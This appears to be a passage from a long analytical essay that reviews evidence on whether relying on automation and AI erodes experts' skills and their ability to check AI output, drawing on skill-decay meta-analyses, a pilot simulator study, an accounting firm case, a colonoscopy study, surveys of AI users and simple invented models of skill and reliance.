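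People lost almost nothing on the day of training and a great deal after more than a year. Arthur and colleagues give that later loss as about 1.4 standard deviations in their summary but 1.27 in their detailed results, where the figure is based on only three data points. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.27 would put the average person below about 90% of people fresh from training. The losses at the intervals in between do not rise steadily. People seem to lose more in two weeks than in three months, which makes no sense for any single skill, probably because each interval combines different tasks.

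The loss also depended on the type of task. Across all gaps, it averaged −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems, and −0.75 for physical ones. It averaged −1.00 where researchers scored accuracy and −0.32 where they scored speed. Checking an explanation is a cognitive task that requires accuracy, so these figures suggest that it is the sort of skill that fades fastest. But the two comparisons overlap, since 95 of the 109 results for cognitive tasks measured accuracy, compared with 50 of the 69 for physical tasks.

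A larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who stopped using such a skill lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues using only studies of movement skills from the same period. The loss of accuracy within the first week was only −0.13, compared with −1.01 in the original. Much of the steep early drop in the 1998 analysis may therefore come from tasks that depend on remembering facts.

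These figures are a poor guide to how much an expert would lose. About 88% of the results in Arthur and colleagues' analysis came from laboratories, where people usually stopped training soon after they reached the required standard. Experts have practised far beyond that point, and earlier reviewers considered extra practice the most important protection against forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found that it had only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included information about it. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, links greater loss to longer gaps and heavier mental demands, but finds only modest loss on complex tasks.

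People who use AI at work also rarely stop using a skill altogether. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) presents a mathematical model of tool use, with its rate of skill loss fitted to the 1998 figures. In the model, people lose skill in proportion to the share of the work they hand over, and rebuild it through the share they keep. That is a reasonable assumption, but the people in the 1998 studies had stopped using their skills without handing any work over.

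### Pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots are a closer comparison to experts working with AI, because they still fly while automation does part of their job. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off one automated system after another. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, almost three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it.

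The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Pilots approaching the airport without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They were more than 10 knots off an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 when the autopilot was flying, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all of this help switched off.

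Navigating without the computer went much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons on the ground, which they had all learned to do in training but none had kept practicing, even occasionally. They still knew how to work the equipment, and 15 of the 16 reached the beacon. But they struggled to consult the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what to do next. Seven pilots misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this sort.

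Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots three faulty instruments, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned them. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Looked at other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| False airspeed on every display | 16 | 15 | 15 |

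Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with a working one elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter strayed from their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did. Someone reading an AI explanation could similarly sense that something is off and not look it up.

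Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on a single day and had no earlier scores to compare, so their study can't show a decline by itself, although it is consistent with the view that automation wears away pilots' thinking skills and is often taken as evidence for it. Some of these pilots may never have been good at navigating by beacon. Part of the evidence for a decline comes from a 1971 experiment, in which pilots who had not flown for four months could still control the aircraft but had become much worse at remembering procedures and tracking their position. The seven pilots in Casner's study who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better with the faults than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

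The pilots' skills may have depended as much on what they thought about while the automation was on as on how often they switched it off. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. Another possible explanation is that pilots who are worse at navigating find it harder to stay interested. If Casner and colleagues are right, an expert who reads AI work attentively may lose less skill than one who approves it without reading closely.

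### The accounting firm

Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* describes an accounting firm whose staff had lost a skill without anyone noticing. The firm had used rule-based software, not AI, to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The software tracked how the assets lost value and produced reports for tax and other purposes, work that the accountants found complex and tedious. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants could not do the work themselves. They had relied on such software for more than a decade, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026).

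The firm discovered that its accountants had lost skills when a client noticed errors in the reports they were now producing by hand. Nobody on the team knew enough to correct the errors, so the firm had to pay the software's supplier to do it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) call such a loss latent deskilling because it shows only when the system is gone.

While the software was running, the accountants lost track of what it was doing, stopped keeping up with tax law because the supplier did that for them, and stopped checking reports before sending them out. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues attribute skill erosion to the weakening of these habits, and add that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge it.

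This case is the clearest example of the process the argument describes, although it covers a single firm and the researchers reconstructed the decline afterwards. Some staff must have left and others joined over the decade, so part of the apparent forgetting may reflect newer staff who never learned the skill. The accountants also had some reason to stop checking, because the software was almost always right, and the manager still considers it highly beneficial. A language model makes more varied mistakes than software that applies fixed rules, which gives its users more reason to check and perhaps more practice in doing so.

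### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence that AI itself erodes expert skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland. These doctors inspect the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that flagged possible adenomas in the live video. It was available only on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

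The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. If nothing else changed, they missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

But a comparison like this can't rule out other changes. The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors. Suppose the doctors find an adenoma in 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from about 61% to 41%, the overall rate would drop from 28.4% to 22.4% without any doctor getting worse. A shift that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the drop. For example, clinics might have begun booking higher-risk patients on days when the AI system was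 available, leaving lower-risk patients for the other days.

Another possibility is that doctors put in less effort. A doctor who withdraws the camera more quickly sees less of the bowel wall and will tend to find fewer adenomas, however skilled she is. She might hurry because the clinic has become busier, or because she has got used to AI pointing things out. The researchers' explanation is closer to reduced effort than to forgetting, since they say that regular exposure to AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it.

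*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published objections, which include several of these points. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. Critics consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a study with too few patients can easily miss a real fall, especially in something as uncommon as an advanced growth.

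Margondai and colleagues also point to an earlier randomised trial in which AI of the same type did not help doctors find more adenomas. That complicates the idea that doctors came to depend on a useful tool, but does not refute it, since people can also become less attentive when using a tool that does not help them.

Disuse seems an unlikely explanation for this result. The doctors performed colonoscopies throughout, some without AI, and three months is a short time for people who have done thousands of procedures to lose the skill. If the drop is real at all, a change in attention seems to me a more likely cause than a change in ability.

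A stronger test would assign endoscopists at random to work with or without AI for several months, then have them all examine the same recorded procedures, in which the researchers knew where the adenomas were. Using the same recordings would rule out differences between patients as an explanation for the results. Paying the doctors for each adenoma they found would help distinguish those who could no longer see the growths from those who had stopped looking hard. The remedy depends on which it is, because a doctor can decide to look harder tomorrow but may need months to rebuild a skill. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

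### Calculators and other earlier tools

People have handed mental work to tools before, often with less damage than critics feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of calculators in classrooms, a 1986 analysis of 79 studies and a 2003 analysis of 54. Both found that students who used calculators got better at calculation and problem solving.

Calculators leave a student with more to do than an AI system does. A student who solves a word problem with a calculator still has to see that it calls for division, and can notice an implausible answer. An AI system will read the problem, choose the operation and explain the result. Margondai and colleagues similarly propose that AI might break the pattern because earlier tools stored information or did sums, while AI also composes the thought. They describe this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. The accounting firm case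 suggests that the amount of work a tool takes over matters more than whether it uses AI, since simple rule-based software was enough to erode skills once it did the whole job.

Satellite navigation is a less reassuring precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. They put little weight on the "Google effect", the tendency to forget what one expects to be able to look up, because attempts to repeat parts of the original experiments have failed.

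The largest body of evidence against a general decline is a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults. Those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This may be partly because people in cognitive decline stop using computers and phones, so the result does not prove that technology protects anyone. It is still evidence against the idea that using such tools makes people generally less able to think.

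The argument about checking doesn't depend on that idea, however, because it concerns specific skills and knowledge, which people can lose while their memory, attention and reasoning stay as good as ever. The accountants had presumably not become less intelligent when they found that they couldn't prepare a fixed-asset report. Evidence that general ability survives suggests that people might easily relearn a subject, but it is weak evidence that they still know it.

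### Which losses affect checking

An expert can lose a lot of skill without becoming worse at checking. An accountant who now takes twice as long to prepare a report by hand may still spot a wrong figure at a glance. The pilots, however, had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, and that skill, unlike tuning a radio beacon, would help them notice that the flight computer was taking them the wrong way.

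The colonoscopy study measured a skill that doctors need to check the AI system's work. A doctor can look at a harmless fold of tissue that the system flags and dismiss it, but she can find an adenoma that the system misses only through her own search. The detection rate without AI therefore roughly measures how well doctors could catch the system's omissions, which are also the hardest errors to notice in a written explanation. The study did not measure how well doctors judged the spots that the system flagged.

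Knowledge can also go out of date without anyone forgetting it. The accountants who stopped following tax law might have remembered the old rules and still approved a report that broke the new ones. Outdated knowledge may be a greater danger than forgetting in fields such as law and medicine, where the rules change every year and professionals learn about the changes mainly because their work requires it.

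The ability to check an answer may fade more slowly than the ability to produce one, since people can often recognise a right answer they could no longer come up with themselves. Arthur and colleagues found an average change in performance of −0.85 on recognition tests and −0.96 on recall tests. The gap is small, and the recognition figure is based on only 19 results. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than noticing an error that nobody has pointed out.

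None of this research directly shows what happens to experts' ability to check AI explanations. The pilots dealt with faulty instruments, the accountants with their own reports and the endoscopists with pictures. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites more relevant recent work, in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors but remained just as confident. However, they may have caught fewer errors because they looked less carefully, not because they had lost knowledge. To find out whether AI use weakens experts' checking, researchers would have to test experts on explanations with planted mistakes, have some work with AI for a year and others without it, and then test everyone on a new set.

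### Getting a skill back

A lost skill does less harm if people can recover it quickly, as one of the Anthropic engineers expected to do. People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. They begin to relearn it during the test meant to measure what they have kept, and *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate the two effects. An expert who struggles with her first unaided case in a year may therefore do much better by the fifth.

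Some skills seem to need more retraining than others. Tatel cites research finding that simple refresher exercises were often not enough for soldiers who operated tank weapons. He also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it, although these students had taken only one course and were not experienced doctors.

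The accountants relearned their work, but in the meantime the firm had sent out reports with errors. Rinta-Kahila does not say how long the relearning took. Relearning also has to happen before the skill is needed. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail has no time to relearn, and half the pilots in the simulator set off the stall warning at least four times before they sorted out the problem. Someone checking an AI explanation usually has more time, but she will use it to relearn only if she realises that she needs to. The accountants realised only because the firm withdrew the software and a client complained, and an expert who keeps using an AI system may get neither warning.

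## Whether heavy users of language models think less critically

People who use AI systems every day may check them less because they make less effort or because they have become less able. Someone who has only stopped trying can still catch a serious mistake if prompted to look, but someone who no longer knows the subject can miss it however hard she looks. The argument about eroding knowledge depends on a loss of ability, but most research on heavy users measures effort, usually by asking people how much effort they make.

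Journalists and researchers often conflate people's mental engagement with their skills. Al-Sibai (2025), in *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* on the news site Futurism, reported on a survey that did not test those skills. Al-Sibai also quoted the researchers' remark that automation can leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared", which summarises Bainbridge's paper rather than their own results. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, warn of an "atrophy of critical thinking" among people who rely too much on AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) defines one sense of the popular term "cognitive debt" as a decline in people's "mental engagement and skills", although engagement can fall while skills stay the same.

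### What workers said about their effort

The survey that Al-Sibai describes is reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). Its 319 participants, recruited online, used generative AI in office and other knowledge work, and gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made six kinds of thinking, such as analysing a problem or evaluating an answer, more or less effortful than without it.

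People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking, such as checking an answer against another source, because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. They did not test whether anyone could find a mistake. The examples they gave participants beforehand, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email, helped people recognise critical thinking in their own work but may also have influenced what they counted as critical thinking.

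Less effort does not necessarily mean less checking. Participants said they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. For example, a researcher who used to spend two hours collecting figures might now spend 20 minutes checking the ones an AI system collected. Lee and colleagues also point out that using an AI answer unchanged is weak evidence that the user was careless, because the user may have judged it and found nothing to change.

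The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking has at least two explanations. Confident people may not bother to check, or their confidence may come from earlier checking. Someone who has checked 50 AI-written emails and found nothing wrong has good reason to become confident. Lee and colleagues adjusted for how much each person generally tends to reflect on their work, so the link probably isn't due only to some people being more reflective than others.

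The finding about self-confidence fits the premise that checking takes subject knowledge, if people are more confident in fields they know. Participants also said they found it hard to improve AI responses in unfamiliar fields. They may never have known those fields, so this lack of ability is not evidence that using AI weakened their abilities.

### Students who use AI routinely

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked about general habits instead of single tasks. They surveyed STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025 and kept 299 of the 392 responses. Students rated how much they agreed with statements about their coursework, their trust in AI and their use of it.

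The researchers scored three habits. Reflection means monitoring one's own understanding and noticing gaps in it. Need for understanding is the wish to know why something works, beyond getting the right answer. They define critical thinking as openness to other views and readiness to question evidence. The table shows how each habit varied with routine AI use in their statistical model. A coefficient of −0.66 means a student whose AI use is one standard deviation higher is likely to score 0.66 standard deviations lower on the habit.

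| Habit, as students rated it | Coefficient for routine AI use |
|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.66 |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Need for understanding | −0.21 |

These associations are substantial, particularly for reflection, but the paper has some reporting errors. For example, it gives a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.34 for need for understanding, which can't be right for a coefficient of −0.21 unless the minus signs are missing.

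Students who trusted AI more also used it more, as did students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers. In the workers' survey, people who were confident in their ability to do the task thought more critically. Confidence with computers is different, and may simply make AI more tempting to use.

Michael Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people found a strong negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking. Later reports differ on how he measured critical thinking. If he scored people on problems with right and wrong answers, the result is evidence about ability. If he used ratings of how often people question what they read, like the ratings that Choudhuri and colleagues collected, it is evidence about people's habits, or their opinions of their habits. Either way, the correlation alone couldn't show that AI use had lowered anyone's score.

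### Which came first

People who think less critically may use AI more. Suppose a university has 50 careful students, who average 4 out of 5 on a reflection questionnaire, and 50 hurried ones, who average 2. When a chatbot becomes available, 10 of the careful students and 40 of the hurried ones become heavy users. Heavy users now average 2.4 and everyone else averages 3.6, although the chatbot has changed nobody's score.

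The statistical model that Choudhuri and colleagues used cannot rule this out. They assumed in advance, from psychological theory, that trust influences use and use influences habits. The data can show how well that model fits, but they can't show which change came first, because the researchers surveyed each student only once. With only two standardised measures, the slope for predicting reflection from AI use is the same as the slope for predicting AI use from reflection. The researchers accept that they found associations and not causes, although they often write of AI "affecting" students' habits.

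A third factor could also produce the pattern. A student with a job and three deadlines in one week has less time to reflect and more reason to ask a chatbot. A dull course could lead students to reflect less and use a chatbot more.

Choudhuri and colleagues found that the link between use and habits was about the same for students in their early and later years, and for students with more and less experience of AI. They take this as a sign that students don't grow into careful users. It also slightly supports the idea that the difference existed before students began using AI, since harm that accumulated with use might be stronger in experienced users. A better test would survey the same students before and after they took up AI, and see whether their scores fell by more than those of students who did not.

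### Confidence in one's own thinking

According to Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking*, a study by Sarah Baldeo published in April 2026 had 1,923 working adults in the United States and Canada use AI for simulated work tasks. Those who relied on it heavily were more likely to feel that it was "doing the thinking" for them and were less confident in their own reasoning. Those who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions were more confident and felt more strongly that the ideas were their own.

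These are reports of how people felt. Baldeo told Time that AI can lead to "cognitive decline or cognitive evolution" depending on how people use it, but a person's confidence can fall without any decline in her thinking. Her lower confidence may be accurate if the AI system did most of the reasoning. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are sure of their own judgement are more likely to overrule a suggestion.

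Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) studied checking more directly in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants in turn. Participants said whether they could check answers to simple, difficult and complex problems. They also worked on the same four maths problems each time, from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under several constraints, and could use ChatGPT.

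| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Said they could check answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| Correct answers, all four problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |
| Correct answers, hardest problem | 50% | 47% | 48% |
| Believed their answer to the hardest problem | 64% | 81% | 94% |
| Said they could prove that answer correct | 67% | 64% | 80% |

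Confidence in checking complex answers fell as daily use rose, but the samples were tiny. The percentages work out to 13 of 20 people who were confident in the first wave and 13 of 22 in the last, so two more confident people in the last wave would have turned the fall into a rise. The drop was larger for difficult problems, from 86% to 68%, but with so few people this could also be chance. Some people left between waves and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. The study had no comparison group without AI.

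Confidence rose when the question was about the hardest problem itself rather than complex problems in general. By the last wave nearly everyone believed their answer, but the share of correct answers had hardly changed. ChatGPT may have made people surer without making them more accurate. The comparison is rough because the survey put the questions about belief and proof to people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, and they may not be the people whose answers the researchers marked. One summary table in the paper gives the final share of correct answers as 13%, which would make the overconfidence look far worse, but the detailed count is 11 of 23 (48%).

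Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test anyone's ability to check answers. The marks can't measure it either, because participants who used ChatGPT may have submitted its answers, right or wrong, as their own. The survey is stronger evidence that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right than that their skills have declined.

### Essays and brain recordings

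The best-known study of AI and thinking is a 2025 preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They had 54 people write essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used neither. Each group worked the same way for three sessions. From the recordings, the researchers estimated connectivity, meaning how strongly signals at different points on the scalp were linked.

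The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity overall, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. The researchers assigned the tools, so the differences can't come from less thoughtful people choosing ChatGPT. But we would expect people to compose less when a machine composes for them. Recording their brain activity while they use ChatGPT doesn't show whether they could still write without it, just as recording someone's leg muscles in a lift doesn't show whether she could still climb the stairs. And a person who can't quote a sentence written by ChatGPT isn't forgetting something she once knew.

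Only the fourth session provides evidence about lasting effects. Of its eighteen participants, those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and those who had written alone now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still seemed less engaged than people who had written unaided all along. If that result is sound, they may have lost a skill, or they may have been unused to writing alone, which they had not done in the earlier sessions.

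Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise several objections to the study in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people. That figure assumes a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the customary 80%, but the fourth session had far too few participants by any reasonable standard. Those participants also wrote on topics they had already seen, and no group repeated a topic with the same tool, so the effect of switching tools can't be separated from the effect of familiarity. In one passage of the original paper, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, and in another passage the result is reversed.

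The statistical analysis of the recordings is also unclear. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses on pairs of electrodes. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 apparent ones. The researchers mention a correction for this but do not make clear how they applied it. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of these connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. In one frequency band, the count was higher for the ChatGPT group than for people writing alone.

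The search-engine group also poses a problem for the idea that handing over work builds up a debt, because they relied on an outside tool but quoted their essays about as well as the people who had no tool. Stanković and colleagues think the results reflect differences in attention during the task more than differences in learning, which would make the study evidence about effort.

### When checking less makes sense

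Even if heavy users do check less, they may be right to. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the cost of missing it and c is the cost of the check. L and c can both be in minutes.

Suppose an AI system gets one summary in ten wrong, a reader who checks would catch half of the errors, and she loses an hour for each error she misses. Checking a summary then saves her 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. If the system improves and gets only one summary in a hundred wrong, the same check saves 18 seconds and she should skip it. But if she would lose 100 hours by missing an error, it is worth spending up to half an hour checking a summary from even the better system. A sensible person would therefore check less as the system improved, while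 continuing to check where mistakes are serious, and could do so without any loss of ability.

Choudhuri and colleagues also argue that handing work to AI can be rational for students when a course rewards speed and doesn't penalize shallow work in the short term. The students may still be harming themselves, because the consequences come later, in an exam or a job, and they may not consider them.

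The calculation can mislead in other ways. The reader may not know p, and is unlikely to find out if she never checks. She may trust the system on questions it often gets wrong because it summarizes well. An error may also harm someone else, such as a client, who would benefit from a check that isn't worth her own time. The formula also leaves out what she learns by checking.

Effort and ability are also hard to tell apart from outside. A reader with little subject knowledge might catch only one error in 20. Checking the less reliable system would then save her only 18 seconds a summary, so she has as good a reason to skip the check as an expert using the more reliable one. A survey would find that both make little effort, although only the expert could check well.

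How much people use AI is also a poor measure of how they use it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes who carries out a step from who sets the goals and makes the final judgement. Someone can have AI do most of the work and still decide what counts as a good answer. After a serious mistake, she might use it just as often but begin comparing its answers with the sources, and a questionnaire about frequency would not record that change.

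### What would show a loss of ability

Researchers could distinguish the two by counting how many planted errors people catch in ordinary use, and then how many they catch when they are warned, given plenty of time and paid for each error they find. The invented figures below show what each explanation predicts.

| Errors caught out of 20 | Light users | Heavy users who make less effort | Heavy users who are less able |
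|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| With a warning, time and payment | 16 | 16 | 9 |

In ordinary use, heavy users who don't evaluate an AI's explanations look the same as those who can't. Only the second condition distinguishes between them.

If heavy users still did worse after the warning and payment, that would show they were less able, but not that AI had made them so. An employer could find out whether it had by giving a new AI system to a random half of its teams six months before the rest, and testing everyone without AI at the start and end of those six months. Hümmer and colleagues recommend planted errors for future studies like theirs, but none of the surveys used them.

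Research of this kind is scarce, at least among people who build AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on risks to mental health and thinking, and none on deskilling. Psychologists and education researchers have done more, but they often rely on self-reports. Ru describes another three-wave survey of AI users, published in 2026, which measured only how people thought their thinking had changed. Its researchers warn that the results don't prove a change in ability. Ru also cites Cash and colleagues (2026), who argue that people who keep handing an activity to AI may fail to learn or maintain that skill, but that this doesn't justify inferring a broad decline in their mental abilities.

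The randomised experiments that take AI away from learners are better evidence, because they test what people can do without it, though lower effort may also explain part of what they find. Records of ordinary study cover a much longer period. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on questions they answered under supervision. This lasting decline was measured by tests rather than opinion, but nobody chose at random which students used AI, and other things changed during those ten years. The students were also still learning the material, so their lower scores suggest that they failed to acquire knowledge, not that they lost skills they already had. And the supervised questions tested whether they had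 retained the material, not whether they could find a mistake in someone else's explanation.

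## Whether the loss feeds on itself

If people who lose skill also hand over more work, as the argument's fourth premise claims, the loss could feed on itself. Otherwise, the work they still do themselves could keep their skill at a lower but steady level.

### An invented model

A small model with invented numbers helps to separate the two cases. Let s be a person's skill at some kind of task, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let r be the share of those tasks that she hands to AI. Each month her skill changes by

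g(1 − r)(1 − s) − d·r·s

The first term is what she gains from the tasks she does herself. It shrinks as s approaches 1, because an expert has less left to learn. The second term is what she loses through the tasks she hands over, and it grows with the skill she has to lose. Her skill stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

s = g(1 − r) / (g(1 − r) + d·r)

Suppose she learns at a rate g of 0.10 and forgets at a rate d of 0.05. If she always hands over 20% of her tasks, her skill settles at 0.89. If she always hands over 90%, it settles at 0.18, which is bad, but the decline stops by itself.

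Now suppose her reliance depends on her skill. She hands over 20% of her tasks while her skill is at least 0.5, and 90% once it drops below that, perhaps because the work has become slow and unpleasant. Her skill then has two stable levels, 0.89 and 0.18, and which one she ends up at depends on her history.

A temporary increase in reliance can therefore become permanent. Say her skill starts at 0.89 and a busy project makes her hand over 90% of her tasks. If the project ends after 14 months, her skill is 0.502, and she goes back to doing most of the work and recovers. If it ends after 15 months, her skill is 0.484, and she keeps handing over 90% and declines towards 0.18. To recover from that level, she would have to do 80% of the work herself for seven months.

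This trap comes from the sudden jump in reliance. If her reliance instead rose steadily as her skill fell, from 20% at full skill to 90% with none, her skill would settle at 0.79 wherever it started. People who know less would still rely on AI more, as the fourth premise claims, but the loss would be modest.

To see what this means for checking, let s also be the share of wrong explanations that she catches.

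| AI system's error rate | Her skill | Errors she misses per 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 11 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 8 |

If she hands over most of her work because the AI system has improved, more errors can get past her than before, even though the system makes fewer. With these numbers, she is better off again only once its error rate falls below about 1.4%.

She may also not see that low error rate, because people give better systems harder work. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a podcast about a working paper on this problem, the strategy professor Alva Taylor argues that AI will always do badly on some tasks for this reason.

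### Whether people who know less rely more

Some of the evidence supports the fourth premise. The novices in *AI Knows Best?* followed an AI system's advice more readily than experienced tutors did, and office workers with less confidence in their own ability reported less critical thinking about AI output. But when Yazan and colleagues had people answer difficult questions with a chatbot, whether they checked it or trusted it depended mainly on attitudes they already had.

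Reliance can also increase without any loss of skill. Krakauer cites an experiment by Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017), in which people who had used the internet to answer some questions became more likely to use it for others. They had presumably not forgotten anything. Their increased reliance was a habit, which a person could break without relearning a subject.

None of these studies measured reliance on AI at several levels of skill, so they can't distinguish a sudden jump in reliance from a gradual increase. The closest real case of a trap is in aviation, where researchers have described pilots who rarely fly by hand, lose confidence, and so prefer the autopilot. Krakauer uses this as evidence that people can get stuck at a high or a low level of skill, but rates the support as moderate and indirect.

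### Tipping points for one person

Krakauer's own model goes further than the invented one, because reliance changes continuously along with skill. His equation for skill has the same form, apart from a ceiling on how much a person can learn. In the letters used above, his equation for reliance is

change in r = β·a·σ(0.5 − s)·(1 − r) − (α(1 − a) + ε)·r

Here a is how available the tool is, from 0 to 1. The function σ climbs steeply from near 0 to near 1 as skill falls past 0.5, so reliance rises quickly once a person is no longer good at the task. The last part describes people giving up the tool, which they do faster when it is less available. Krakauer sets β at 3, α at 1, ε at 0.1, the learning rate at 1 and the forgetting rate at 1.2.

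With these values, there are two stable levels of skill when availability is between about 0.38 and 0.87. Above 0.87 the higher level disappears, and even an expert's skill ends up at about 0.07. If the tool is always available to an expert with a skill of 0.9, the reliance equation has her handing over about 20% of the work, and she then loses skill more than twice as fast as she rebuilds it. As her skill drops she hands over more, so the decline continues even without a busy project to trigger it. Making the tool slightly less available afterwards doesn't help, because she recovers only if availability falls below 0.38.

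How much people can learn through a tool depends on how much of its working they can reconstruct. Map readers can learn the layout of a city from the map, while a satnav gives directions without showing how it chose them. In Krakauer's model, no amount of earlier skill protects people from losing knowledge if the tool hides enough of its working. But he assumes people always work with the tool and learn only through it. A lawyer who uses an AI system can also read the statute, so the system's opacity doesn't limit what she can learn about the law.

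Krakauer fitted only part of the model to measurements. From the skill-loss data that Arthur and colleagues collected in 1998, he estimates that unused cognitive skills take about 48 days to reach half of their eventual loss, compared with 106 days for physical skills. Those data are weak evidence about experienced professionals. The thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 follow from round parameter values and have no meaning outside the model. Krakauer proposes a direct test in which researchers make a tool more available to a group of people, then less available again, and see whether their skill returns by the same path. Nobody has yet reported doing this.

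Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model two general abilities instead of a particular skill. One is fluid reasoning (F), the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the other is accumulated knowledge (C). Without AI, the yearly rates of change are

change in F = 8.37 − 0.244·F + 0.125·C

change in C = 2.13 − 0.155·C + 0.161·F

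The two abilities, F and C, support each other and settle at about 88 and 105 on a scale like that of IQ tests. AI alters the four coefficients that multiply F and C, and its effect grows steeply as AI capability catches up with human ability. A fall in human ability makes AI relatively more capable, which strengthens its effect, so a loop can form.

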